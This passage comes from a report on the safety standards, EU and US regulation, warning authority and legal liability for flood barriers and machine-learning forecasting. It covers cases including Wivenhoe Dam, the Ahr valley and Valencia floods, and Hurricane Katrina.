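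Dutch law also sets a signalling value for each yearly limit, usually one class stricter than the limit. When a defence crosses this value, its manager should still have enough time to improve it before it exceeds the legal limit.

A storm surge barrier that fails to close 1 time in 10 still stops nine surges out of ten, so it would make no sense to take it out of service for exceeding its permitted probability of not closing. Rijkswaterstaat kept the Maeslant Barrier in service after the 2003 estimate put that probability at 1 in 10. Exceeding the limit leads instead to repairs, spending and questions from parliament.

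### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly. Engineers decide how reliable each safety function has to be and give it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The table shows the levels for functions needed no more than once a year. The last column gives the number of demands, calculated with the p = 3/n rule, that a system would have to handle without failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the minimum for its level.

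| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues (2008), in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods*, describe BOS, the Maeslant Barrier's decision software, as a level 4 system. If BOS failed once in 10,000 closures, its failure rate would be 1% of what the law allows for the whole barrier.

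No barrier will ever close 30,000 times in storms, so the standard relies on evidence other than storm closures. Engineers calculate the probability of hardware failure from component failure rates, duplication and testing intervals. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard prescribes how to develop software, with written safety requirements, tests linked to those requirements and strict control of changes.

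IEC 61508 sets stricter requirements for higher safety integrity levels. It highly recommends formal methods for specifying level 4 software, but not for level 1. An independent person can assess a level 1 function, but an independent organisation must assess a level 4 function.

Level 4 therefore describes how carefully the developers had to build BOS. It is not a measured failure rate.

### Why learned models don't fit

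An engineer can specify that a barrier must close when the forecast exceeds 3.00 metres, then test the software at 2.99 and 3.01. A machine-learning model that forecasts surges would need a requirement such as "predict the peak to within 20 centimetres in every severe storm". Nobody can list all those storms or state the correct output for each one in advance, so the training data have to take the place of a full specification.

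Reviewing an LSTM's code doesn't help much, because the program is short and its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, several million of them in a network the size of ECMWF's AIFL. Programmers often check that their tests have run every line of code, but this also helps little, because a forecast for one calm day runs almost every line of an LSTM. Retraining can change all the numbers, so engineers can't limit their new tests to the part they changed.

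The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. It advises against using AI to correct faults in software at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, which is a different task from forecasting. The standard therefore doesn't ban forecasts made by machine learning, but it gives engineers no accepted way to show that they are safe enough.

*Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) addresses this gap, though as a technical report it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It classifies AI systems by how directly they can affect a safety function and how well existing methods can verify them. A neural network that could trigger the closure of the Maeslant Barrier would need the most scrutiny. A pump optimiser would need much less if a separate interlock prevented it from causing harm.

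If existing methods can't verify a model, the report suggests adding conventional safeguards. A supervisor program can keep the model's output within safe limits or switch to a simpler system, and a second system of a different design can check the model. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

Engineers could keep using the conventional forecast to close a flood barrier and let a machine-learning model trigger additional closures but never cancel one. If the model missed a surge, it could not prevent a closure triggered by the conventional forecast, and the existing safety evidence for the conventional system would still apply. But the model could trigger a needless closure while the river was high, so engineers would have to assess that danger separately.

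### Does the EU AI Act cover flood defence?

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but does not mention flood protection.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support a narrow reading of the list of high-risk uses. Under the draft, the list is exhaustive, "supply of water" means drinking water and waste water, and "road traffic" excludes waterways. The user must also be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity, and the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Tools that only inform people don't qualify. On this reading, neither a learned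 controller at the Maeslant Barrier nor a river forecast would be high-risk.

A broader reading starts from the purpose of the entry, which is to prevent failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale, as the failure of a storm surge barrier could. The Commission also reads "supply of water" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, to include waste water. One of its examples of a high-risk system links water-level data to lock management for road traffic in flood-risk scenarios. If a lock can count because a road depends on it, a barrier that keeps a motorway tunnel dry might count too. Rijkswaterstaat runs the national motorways as well as the barriers, so it might also meet the condition about the user.

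The narrow reading is stronger for barriers because the legislators named the sectors they wanted to cover, and the law's general purpose can't add a sector to a closed list. The lock example also depends on managing road traffic, while the Maeslant Barrier's main purpose is to protect cities from the sea.

Urban drainage is more likely to fall within the Act because combined sewers carry both rain and waste water, and the Commission includes waste water collection among the covered services. If a designated sewer operator used a learned controller whose failure could push sewage into homes, the controller could well be high-risk. A barrier that protects two million people might then use the same type of controller without having to meet the strict rules that apply in a city's sewers.

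*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which changed the Act in July 2026, also affects pump controllers. Under the regulation, AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still is. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity would therefore be a safety component if a malfunction could leave them off in a storm, but it would be high-risk only if it also met the other conditions for that status.

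The Commission published its draft guidelines two months before that change, and the draft excludes optimisation tools that have no direct protective function. The final version will have to address tools meant only to save money whose failure could still cause a flood. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines won't be binding even after adoption, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. The Commission could also propose adding flood protection to the list.

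Flood systems might come under the Act in two other ways. A learned model that decides which neighbourhoods rescuers reach first could fall under a separate entry on dispatching emergency services. AI that is a safety component in a machine can be high-risk under product law, and Rijkswaterstaat already applies machine-safety rules to the Maeslant Barrier's controls. But those rules mainly protect people near the machine, such as a technician beside a moving dock door, so they probably would not cover a decision to protect a whole city.

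### Is BOS an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text excludes systems that operate automatically using rules defined only by people. BOS follows such rules and doesn't learn from past storms, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act, even though it can close a major port without human approval.

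BOS fits the exclusion better because it follows its script and doesn't infer how to decide. The argument for covering it is that the Act includes logic-based systems that infer from knowledge supplied by people, and BOS combines many measurements into a decision.

Replacing its water-level simulation with a neural network would change this, because the network would learn from data how to predict water levels. BOS would then contain an AI system, even if the 3.00-metre rule stayed the same. However, in guidelines from February 2025, the Commission excluded from the definition of an AI system some machine learning that only speeds up established physics models, such as approximating cloud processes in a weather forecast.

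This makes the AI Act a poor way to judge which flood systems are dangerous, because a mistake in a written rule can also leave a gate open. In rule-based systems, controlling that risk depends on the Dutch closure limits and engineering standards.

### Human oversight and the delayed dates

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

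The European Commission says that adding human approval doesn't by itself remove a system from the high-risk category. A sewer operator couldn't avoid the rules by having an employee click "accept" before each pump starts.

A flood gate has no single safe position, so a stop button that froze it in place would not be enough. Designers of a learned gate controller would need to specify which simpler controller takes over when the learned one is stopped, or where the gates should go at each combination of water levels.

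Legislators postponed these duties in 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI in listed uses, such as water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as machines | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in listed uses that public authorities already had in use | 2 August 2030 |

The first two dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, and the last comes from *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The 2030 date matters most for flood control because public authorities run most of the equipment. Existing systems that private companies use are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

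Delays in writing the technical standards contributed to the postponement. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management. A water authority buying a machine-learning controller still has no official European standard for testing its accuracy or human oversight.

### Critical infrastructure and network security

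The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated organisations to assess and prepare for threats, including natural disasters, and to report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Its list of sectors includes drinking water and waste water, so a waterworks may have a legal duty to prepare for floods. The list has no sector for flood protection, which would include flood barriers.

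The directive also covers central government bodies, which could bring in Rijkswaterstaat. NIS2, the EU's network security directive, covers similar sectors and also central government. It requires basic cybersecurity measures, an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Countries can go further under national law, and the Netherlands has long treated protection from water as a vital process. But that national status wouldn't add flood defence to the AI Act's list.

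Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to the equipment regardless of who uses it. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* explains that the Act covers connected products sold in the EU, including industrial controllers with remote monitoring, and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, or longer if customers expect to use the equipment for longer.

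This could help barrier operators, who keep control systems for 15 years or more. The controllers at the Hartel Barrier and on the Maeslant Barrier's locomobiles are Siemens models connected to Windows monitoring systems. But the law doesn't cover software that an agency writes for its own use and never sells.

### The United States

American dam safety rules depend on who owns the dam. State agencies regulate most dams, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates most non-federal hydropower dams, and the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation oversee their own. Regulators commonly require inspections and emergency plans for dams whose failure could kill people. Unlike the Netherlands, the United States has no general federal limit on how often a flood gate may fail to close.

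The US government recognises flood defences more clearly than the AI Act does, because its "dams" sector of critical infrastructure includes levees and hurricane barriers. However, most of its AI guidance for operators is voluntary. The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations to set up governance and to identify, measure and manage risks. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 framework for critical infrastructure divides responsibilities among AI developers, operators and public bodies. The CISA principles on AI in industrial equipment are also voluntary.

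Federal agencies have stricter duties. Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, AI that controls safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is presumed to be "high-impact". Agencies using such AI must test it before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. These requirements could apply to a learned controller at a federal dam, but not at a dam owned by a town or a private company.

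### Who may issue a flood warning

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, encourages national meteorological and hydrological services to use AI forecasts alongside physics-based models. It also holds that these services should be the authoritative source of warnings in their countries. Its members supported that role in the 2019 Geneva Declaration, which also called for closer cooperation with private companies.

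The WMO can't enforce this position, so a private alert's legal status depends on the country. In Japan, the national meteorological agency has the main authority to issue warnings, but a 2023 reform allowed private companies to forecast floods if they have a permit. South African law bars anyone from issuing a severe weather warning without the national weather service's written permission. In the United States, companies can publish their own forecasts.

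A single official source of warnings helps when forecasts disagree. If a company's app predicts a severe flood and the national service expects none, residents have to decide which to believe, perhaps with only an hour to leave. But if the national service has no forecast for their river, suppressing the private one could lead to deaths. A sensible compromise is to publish private forecasts with a clear label and a link to official warnings, and to send them at the same time to the responsible agency, which can check them and issue official warnings based on them.

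Google's Flood Hub forecasts, which are not official warnings, would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, because they inform people but do not control infrastructure. If so, Google could offer them in the EU without meeting the Act's accuracy and testing requirements for high-risk systems, and the Act would not require it to publish how many floods the forecasts miss.

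## Who is responsible when a warning or a gate fails

After a flood, a court asks who had a legal duty to act and did not meet it, whether that failure caused the harm, and who must pay or face punishment. A case can fail on any of these questions.

### One flood, four parties

Suppose a barrier closes when the forecast water level reaches 3.00 metres. A supplier's machine-learning model predicts 2.60 metres. The public forecaster has a second model that predicts 3.10 metres, but the forecaster passes on only the lower figure. The operator leaves the gates open, and the water reaches 3.30 metres. The authority had never tested the supplier's model on severe storms.

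| Party | Duty | Did a failure cause the flood? | Who pays or faces punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Report that the forecasts disagree | Only if the operator would then have closed the gates | Usually the employer |
| Operator | Follow the procedure and question obvious errors | Hard to show if the operator saw only 2.60 | Usually the employer |
| Software supplier | Meet the contract and product safety law | Only if a sound model would have predicted at least 3.00 | The supplier |
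| Public authority | Choose, test and staff the system | Probably, if tests would have revealed the error | The authority, unless the law protects it |

More than one party can be responsible. In many countries an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). Criminal law focuses on individuals and requires stronger proof.

### Wivenhoe Dam: the manual and the forecasts

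Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, supplies drinking water and holds back floods. It counts as full for water supply when the water level reaches 67.0 metres. Between that level and 75.5 metres, it can hold another 1.16 billion cubic metres of floodwater. The first of three plugs is designed to wash away when the water reaches 75.7 metres, releasing water that nobody can control.

The dam's engineers worked from a manual that they had largely written themselves. It ranked the safety of the dam first, then protection of urban areas, then rural life. New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) sets out its four strategies:

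| Strategy | Level in the dam | Main concern | Target for the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Keeping rural bridges open | Releases of at most 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Transition from bridges to urban areas | At most 3,500 m³/s at Lowood |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Urban areas | At most 4,000 m³/s at Moggill |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Safety of the dam | Secondary to the dam's safety |

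The engineers had to choose a strategy from predicted levels and flows, using the best rainfall forecast available.

Extreme rain fell from 9 to 11 January 2011. The engineers released large volumes of water from Wivenhoe Dam to keep it from failing. Two tributaries below the dam were also running high, and the river flooded parts of Brisbane and Ipswich. The dam's releases made up 39% to 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' summary of the first judgment in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019).

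Rodriguez & Sons, a flooded sports shop, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. The defendants were Seqwater, which owned the dam; SunWater, which Seqwater had hired to manage floods; and the State of Queensland. Between them, they employed the four engineers. Rodriguez argued that the engineers had planned only for rain that had already fallen and had given the bridges priority over the city. It also argued that releasing water earlier, based on the forecasts, would have left room in the dam for the storm.

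### The 2019 finding and the 2021 appeal

In November 2019 the trial judge found the engineers negligent. The manual required them to use rainfall forecasts and to prioritise urban areas over bridges, and they had done neither properly. The judge called the failures systemic rather than reasonable mistakes made under pressure.

To prove causation, an expert for Rodriguez simulated how competent engineers would have run the dam under the same manual. A hydraulic model of the river then showed that the shop would have stayed dry. The judge accepted this evidence and held each employer liable for its own engineers. The judge later divided the damages 50% to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the State.

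SunWater and the State settled for 440 million Australian dollars. A judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the flood victims. Seqwater, the largest of the three defendants, appealed alone and won that September, but its win did not clear the other two.

The appeal depended largely on the standard of care. The trial judge had asked whether the engineers took reasonable care. The appeal court instead applied section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, which protects public authorities by treating their conduct as wrongful only if no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable.

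The appeal court also rejected an assumption behind the findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January, that engineers should predict the dam's level as if they would release no water. In its view, engineers could reasonably count the planned releases. Suppose the dam stands at 67.8 metres and a forecast storm would take it to 69.0 with the gates shut, but only to 68.3 with the planned releases. Engineers who ignored the releases would predict a level above 68.5 metres and move to W2 or W3, while those who counted them would stay on W1, with smaller releases.

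The appeal court rejected Seqwater's argument that the engineers could base their strategy on rain already on the ground rather than on forecasts. But the court held that departing from the manual was not in itself a breach of the lower standard, and it gave weight to the fact that Seqwater's engineers had followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater.

### Following or overriding a model

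The Wivenhoe case suggests how a court might treat an operator who has a learned model, although no such model was involved there and a judgment under Queensland law doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

If the written procedure tells the operator to use the model, an operator who ignores it needs a reason. Following it is legally safer but does not guarantee protection from liability. Queensland law protected a dam owner who observed the manual only if the owner also acted honestly and without negligence. An operator who followed a forecast of falling water while the gauges showed the water rising fast would be in a weak position under an ordinary negligence standard, though perhaps not under section 36.

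Overriding a model isn't negligent in itself either, and sometimes it will be the operator's duty. But it carries a particular legal risk, because the rejected recommendation is on file and a claimant can simulate what would have happened if the operator had followed it. In Rodriguez, an expert had to work out what the engineers should have done. An operator who follows a bad recommendation leaves no rejected alternative on record for a claimant to use. That could lead cautious staff to accept the model's output even when they have good grounds for doubt.

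An authority can reduce this pressure by saying in advance who may override the model, on what grounds and whom they must tell. Under the Wivenhoe manual, for example, the senior engineer had to try to contact the chair of Seqwater and a senior state official before departing from its procedures.

### The Ahr valley, July 2021

In both the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley and the 2024 flood in Valencia, officials had information about the danger but warned many people too late. Neither case was a failure of machine learning.

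The timeline uses figures from the state environment agency, which forecast the river, and the state justice minister's account of the alerts, given in Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 23.04.2024* (2024).

| 14 July 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:34 | A first phone alert warns of local flooding and tells people to avoid cellars |
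| Mid-afternoon | The forecast for Altenahr is about 5 metres, against a 2016 record of 3.71 |
| 17:40 | The district's emergency command meets |
| Early evening | The forecast falls to about 4 metres, then rises again |
| 19:35 | A second alert tells people to avoid ground-floor flats |
| 20:45 | The Altenahr gauge sends its last reading, 5.75 metres |
| About 21:00 | The command recognises the danger to the lower valley |
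| About 22:00 | The command raises the alert to the highest level |
| 23:09 | The district advises people within 50 metres of the river to leave |

The flood killed 135 people in the valley. Prosecutors investigated Jürgen Pföhler, then head of the district, and the man who led the emergency command. They concluded that both had a legal duty to protect the public, and they found breaches of duty. The district had no proper command staff, and Pföhler was at the command post for only about an hour, though he should have been there throughout.

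They nevertheless closed the case in April 2024, mainly because they could not prove causation. Under German criminal law, an omission causes a death only if the required action would have prevented it with a probability bordering on certainty, so reducing the risk isn't enough. Some victims had ignored warnings or gone back for belongings, and others had been asleep.

This standard is very hard to meet after a flood. Suppose an earlier warning would have given each of the 135 victims a 60% chance of survival. About 81 would have lived, so the delay would almost certainly have caused deaths. But no individual death would meet the standard, because each victim would have had a 40% chance of dying even with the earlier warning.

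The prosecutors also found that no forecast had predicted such an extreme and fast-moving flood. The forecasts did underestimate its size, but the afternoon forecast of 5 metres was already more than a metre above the record.

A victim's parents tried to force a prosecution. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Koblenz rejected their 4,208-page application because it lacked a coherent account of the facts, including the forecasts, gauge levels and warnings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Eltern trauern um Tochter*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach Katastrophe* reports that they took the case to Germany's constitutional court in October.

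Pföhler may still face a penalty. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut* reports that the state has asked an administrative court to take away his pension for serious breaches of official duty. A disciplinary case doesn't require proof that the breaches killed anyone. Pföhler denies the accusations.

### Valencia, October 2024

| 29 October 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 | Spain's weather agency has a red warning in force for Valencia province |
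| Midday | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, says the storm should ease by about 18:00 |
| 17:00 | The emergency coordination centre meets |
| 18:43 | The river authority reports 1,686 m³/s in the Poyo ravine |
| 18:55 | The gauge there sends its last reading, 2,282 m³/s |
| 19:00 | The emergencies minister, Salomé Pradas, discusses the wording of a phone alert |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

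The red warning, Mazón's statement and the 19:00 recording appear in RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026), and the flow figures come from the river authority. La Región's *La jueza pide imputar a Mazón por su negligencia en la dana* (2026) reports the investigating judge's finding that nearly all the victims were already dead by 20:11. Europa Press' *El ICAV certifica a la jueza de la dana* gives the latest death toll for the province as 234.

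Disagreement over the wording of the warning caused part of the delay. Ballester (2026), in *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón*, reports testimony from a senior emergency official that the centre was debating whether to tell people to stay indoors and replacing words that seemed too Catalan. A more accurate river forecast would not have prevented this part of the delay.

In February 2026 the investigating judge asked the regional high court to investigate Mazón, who had spent nearly five hours of the emergency in a restaurant. The court refused in March and confirmed its refusal in April. According to Levante-EMV's *El TSJCV confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (2026), the court held that the law gave command of the emergency exclusively to Pradas, that the president had no specific legal duty to act, and that nobody becomes a criminal merely by holding the highest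 office.

José Antonio Martín Pallín, a retired Supreme Court judge, disagrees with the high court and argues that the region's founding statute did give its president a duty to protect the public (González Marzo, 2026, *Martín Pallín, magistrat emèrit del Suprem, sobre Mazón*). The high court's reading fits criminal law's focus on specific duties, but it leaves the person with the most political power outside the case.

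Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, remain under investigation. In September 2026 the judge extended the inquiry by six months, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción* (2026). A month later the judge wrote that there were clear signs that deaths in La Torre, on the edge of Valencia, could have been avoided, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026). By early December the case had not come to trial.

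Causation may be easier to prove in Valencia than in the Ahr valley, where many people had received a warning and stayed. According to infoLibre's *La jueza de la dana pide al TSJCV imputar a Mazón*, the judge considers the lack of warnings the common link between a great many of the deaths. But the high court has said that a conviction would require proof that the action that was not taken would have prevented the deaths.

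### When the law protects the government

In the United States, a flood victim who proves that the federal government's negligence caused the damage can still recover nothing, because section 3 of the Flood Control Act of 1928 exempts the government from liability "of any kind" for damage from floods or flood waters. Congress passed the act after the Mississippi flood of 1927, when it was committing the government to an enormous levee programme and did not want it to be liable for the losses of everyone behind the levees.

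Lawsuits over Hurricane Katrina tested this immunity. In August 2005, floodwalls and levees built by the US Army Corps of Engineers failed, and about 80% of New Orleans flooded. In 2008 a federal judge, Stanwood Duval, sharply criticised the Corps but dismissed the claims over the city's drainage canals because their walls were flood-control works.

Other residents sued over the Mississippi River–Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel that the Corps had allowed to erode until it threatened a nearby levee. Since the channel served navigation, Duval ruled that the 1928 act did not apply, and in 2009 he awarded several plaintiffs about $720,000. An appeals court upheld the award in March 2012, then reversed itself six months later. It still held that the 1928 act did not apply, but found that the Corps was protected by a different rule, under which the government isn't liable for decisions that involve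 policy judgement, even if they are bad.

If a federal agency used a learned controller on a flood-control dam, the 1928 act would probably block most claims for flood damage, whatever the controller did. The controller's supplier might have less protection. In the Katrina litigation, an appeals court ruled in 2010 that a contractor working near one of the floodwalls couldn't share the government's immunity, because the Corps had not given it precise enough specifications. The contractor later won at trial on the facts. A software company that designs its own model from loose specifications could also be denied immunity.

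The case for immunity is that governments might build fewer flood defences if every failure could bankrupt them. But immunity leaves victims dependent on Congress for compensation, and a court may never decide whether the agency was careless. Queensland's section 36 is a compromise that leaves authorities liable for extreme failures.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

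The directive lets individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for work. A family whose home flooded because a learned controller kept a pump switched off could sue the controller's manufacturer. A business like Rodriguez & Sons could not use the directive to claim for its ruined stock.

Proving a defect in a neural network would normally require access to the model and an expert to examine it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

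- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

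The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The presumption based on safety rules may rarely help flood victims, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably don't cover most flood barriers.

A missed flood doesn't by itself prove that a forecasting model is defective, because every model misses some. A court would have to decide how many misses people should expect, which is much harder than deciding whether a stuck pump is defective. A supplier that published its miss rate for rare floods would have a clearer defence than one that published only an average score.

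The directive does not treat information as a product, and no court has settled whether this excludes public forecasts such as Flood Hub's. A homeowner could argue that Flood Hub is software that malfunctioned, while Google could reply that the homeowner relied on a published forecast, which is information.

The directive also doesn't cover much of what went wrong in the cases above, such as an official's delay or a badly staffed command post. Claims over such failures still depend on national law. An authority that writes control software for its own barrier is probably not a manufacturer under the directive, since it isn't acting commercially, but a company that supplied a new control system for the Maeslant Barrier in 2030 would be one.

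### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it, rather than on the system or its designers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over and the confused pilots had to take control.

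The main reply is that someone must remain answerable. If a forecast, a threshold, a maintenance budget and a software update all contribute to a flood, each person involved can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. An agency that can blame "the system" has less reason to fix it, and victims have nobody to question.

Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if the named person has to be the one in the control room. Consider three ways in which the Maeslant Barrier, which closes itself, might fail:

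When the forecast is too low, the software does not order the gate to close, and the team on duty sees the same forecast. Blaming the team would be a clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone, because they had neither better information nor a reason to intervene. The official who approved the forecast model for this use should answer for the failure.

If the team cancels a correct gate closure, its leader should explain the decision, because the team had control. Whether the leader deserves punishment depends on what the screens showed and how much time the team had.

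The barrier's official reliability depends on the team repairing failed pumps in time. The agency chose to rely on those repairs, so it must answer for the training, staffing and spare parts that make them possible, even when a failure to repair a pump in time looks like human error.

People can also misuse Elish's argument. In November 2026 Pradas said that she was tired of being everyone's scapegoat, according to Europa Press' *Pradas niega haber pedido la grabación del audio de la dana manipulado*. But the high court found that she held the legal command, and the recordings show her giving instructions on the alert. She was actively involved, although a court has yet to decide whether she committed a crime. Elish's argument fits the operators at IJmuiden much better, because their alarm never sounded.

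An authority can partly settle who is responsible before a flood by naming who approves each model, who sets the threshold and who may override a command. Each of them needs the power to refuse, because an official who must sign off a model but can't delay its launch can be blamed for a failure they had no power to prevent.

### Records an inquiry would need

At the Wivenhoe trial, one engineer accepted that he could not remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood, and another gave similar evidence. In Valencia, video from the coordination centre stayed hidden for ten months. Ballester reports that it contradicted Pradas's claim that technicians alone had handled the alert. Someone had also manipulated and leaked a recording of a call with the weather agency. Automatic records would have helped in each case if nobody involved could alter them.

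| Record | What it lets an inquiry establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, including its learned parameters | Which model was running, and whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
| Inputs as they arrived, with gaps and delays | Whether the model failed or received bad data |
| Every forecast, with its probabilities and time of issue | What anyone could have known at each moment |
| Threshold and procedure in force | Whether the forecast should have triggered action |
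| Commands, and the measured response of gates and pumps | Whether the decision or the machinery failed |
| Overrides, with the person, time and reason | Who took control and why |
| Screens, alarms and drafts of public alerts | What staff saw, and where a warning was held up |

Reconstructing a forecast after a failure requires the original inputs. Agencies often correct rainfall and gauge data after a storm, and rerunning the model on the corrected data may produce a different forecast from the one issued at the time. The clocks on the forecast server and the gate controls also have to agree, because a ten-minute difference could make it impossible to tell whether a command came before or after a warning.

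With a complete record, investigators could rerun the same model and test alternatives, such as a working rain gauge or the previous model version. They can't do that with a person's memory, and a rerun would not show how an operator understood the forecast, so operators have to record their reason for an override at the time. One line would be enough, such as "gauge at the bridge reads 40 cm above the model", and staff could dictate it during an emergency.

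Storage is a minor obstacle, since a river model with several million parameters takes up only tens of megabytes. Access is harder because a supplier may treat the model as a trade secret. The purchase contract should therefore give the authority the right to keep a copy. An independent body could hold a duplicate of the logs, which would make later changes easy to detect.

Authorities would also have to keep these records for a long time. The Wivenhoe trial began almost seven years after the flood, and the appeal ended more than ten years after it. The EU directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product reaches the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A learned model might go through dozens of versions in that time, and the version that matters is the one running during the flood.
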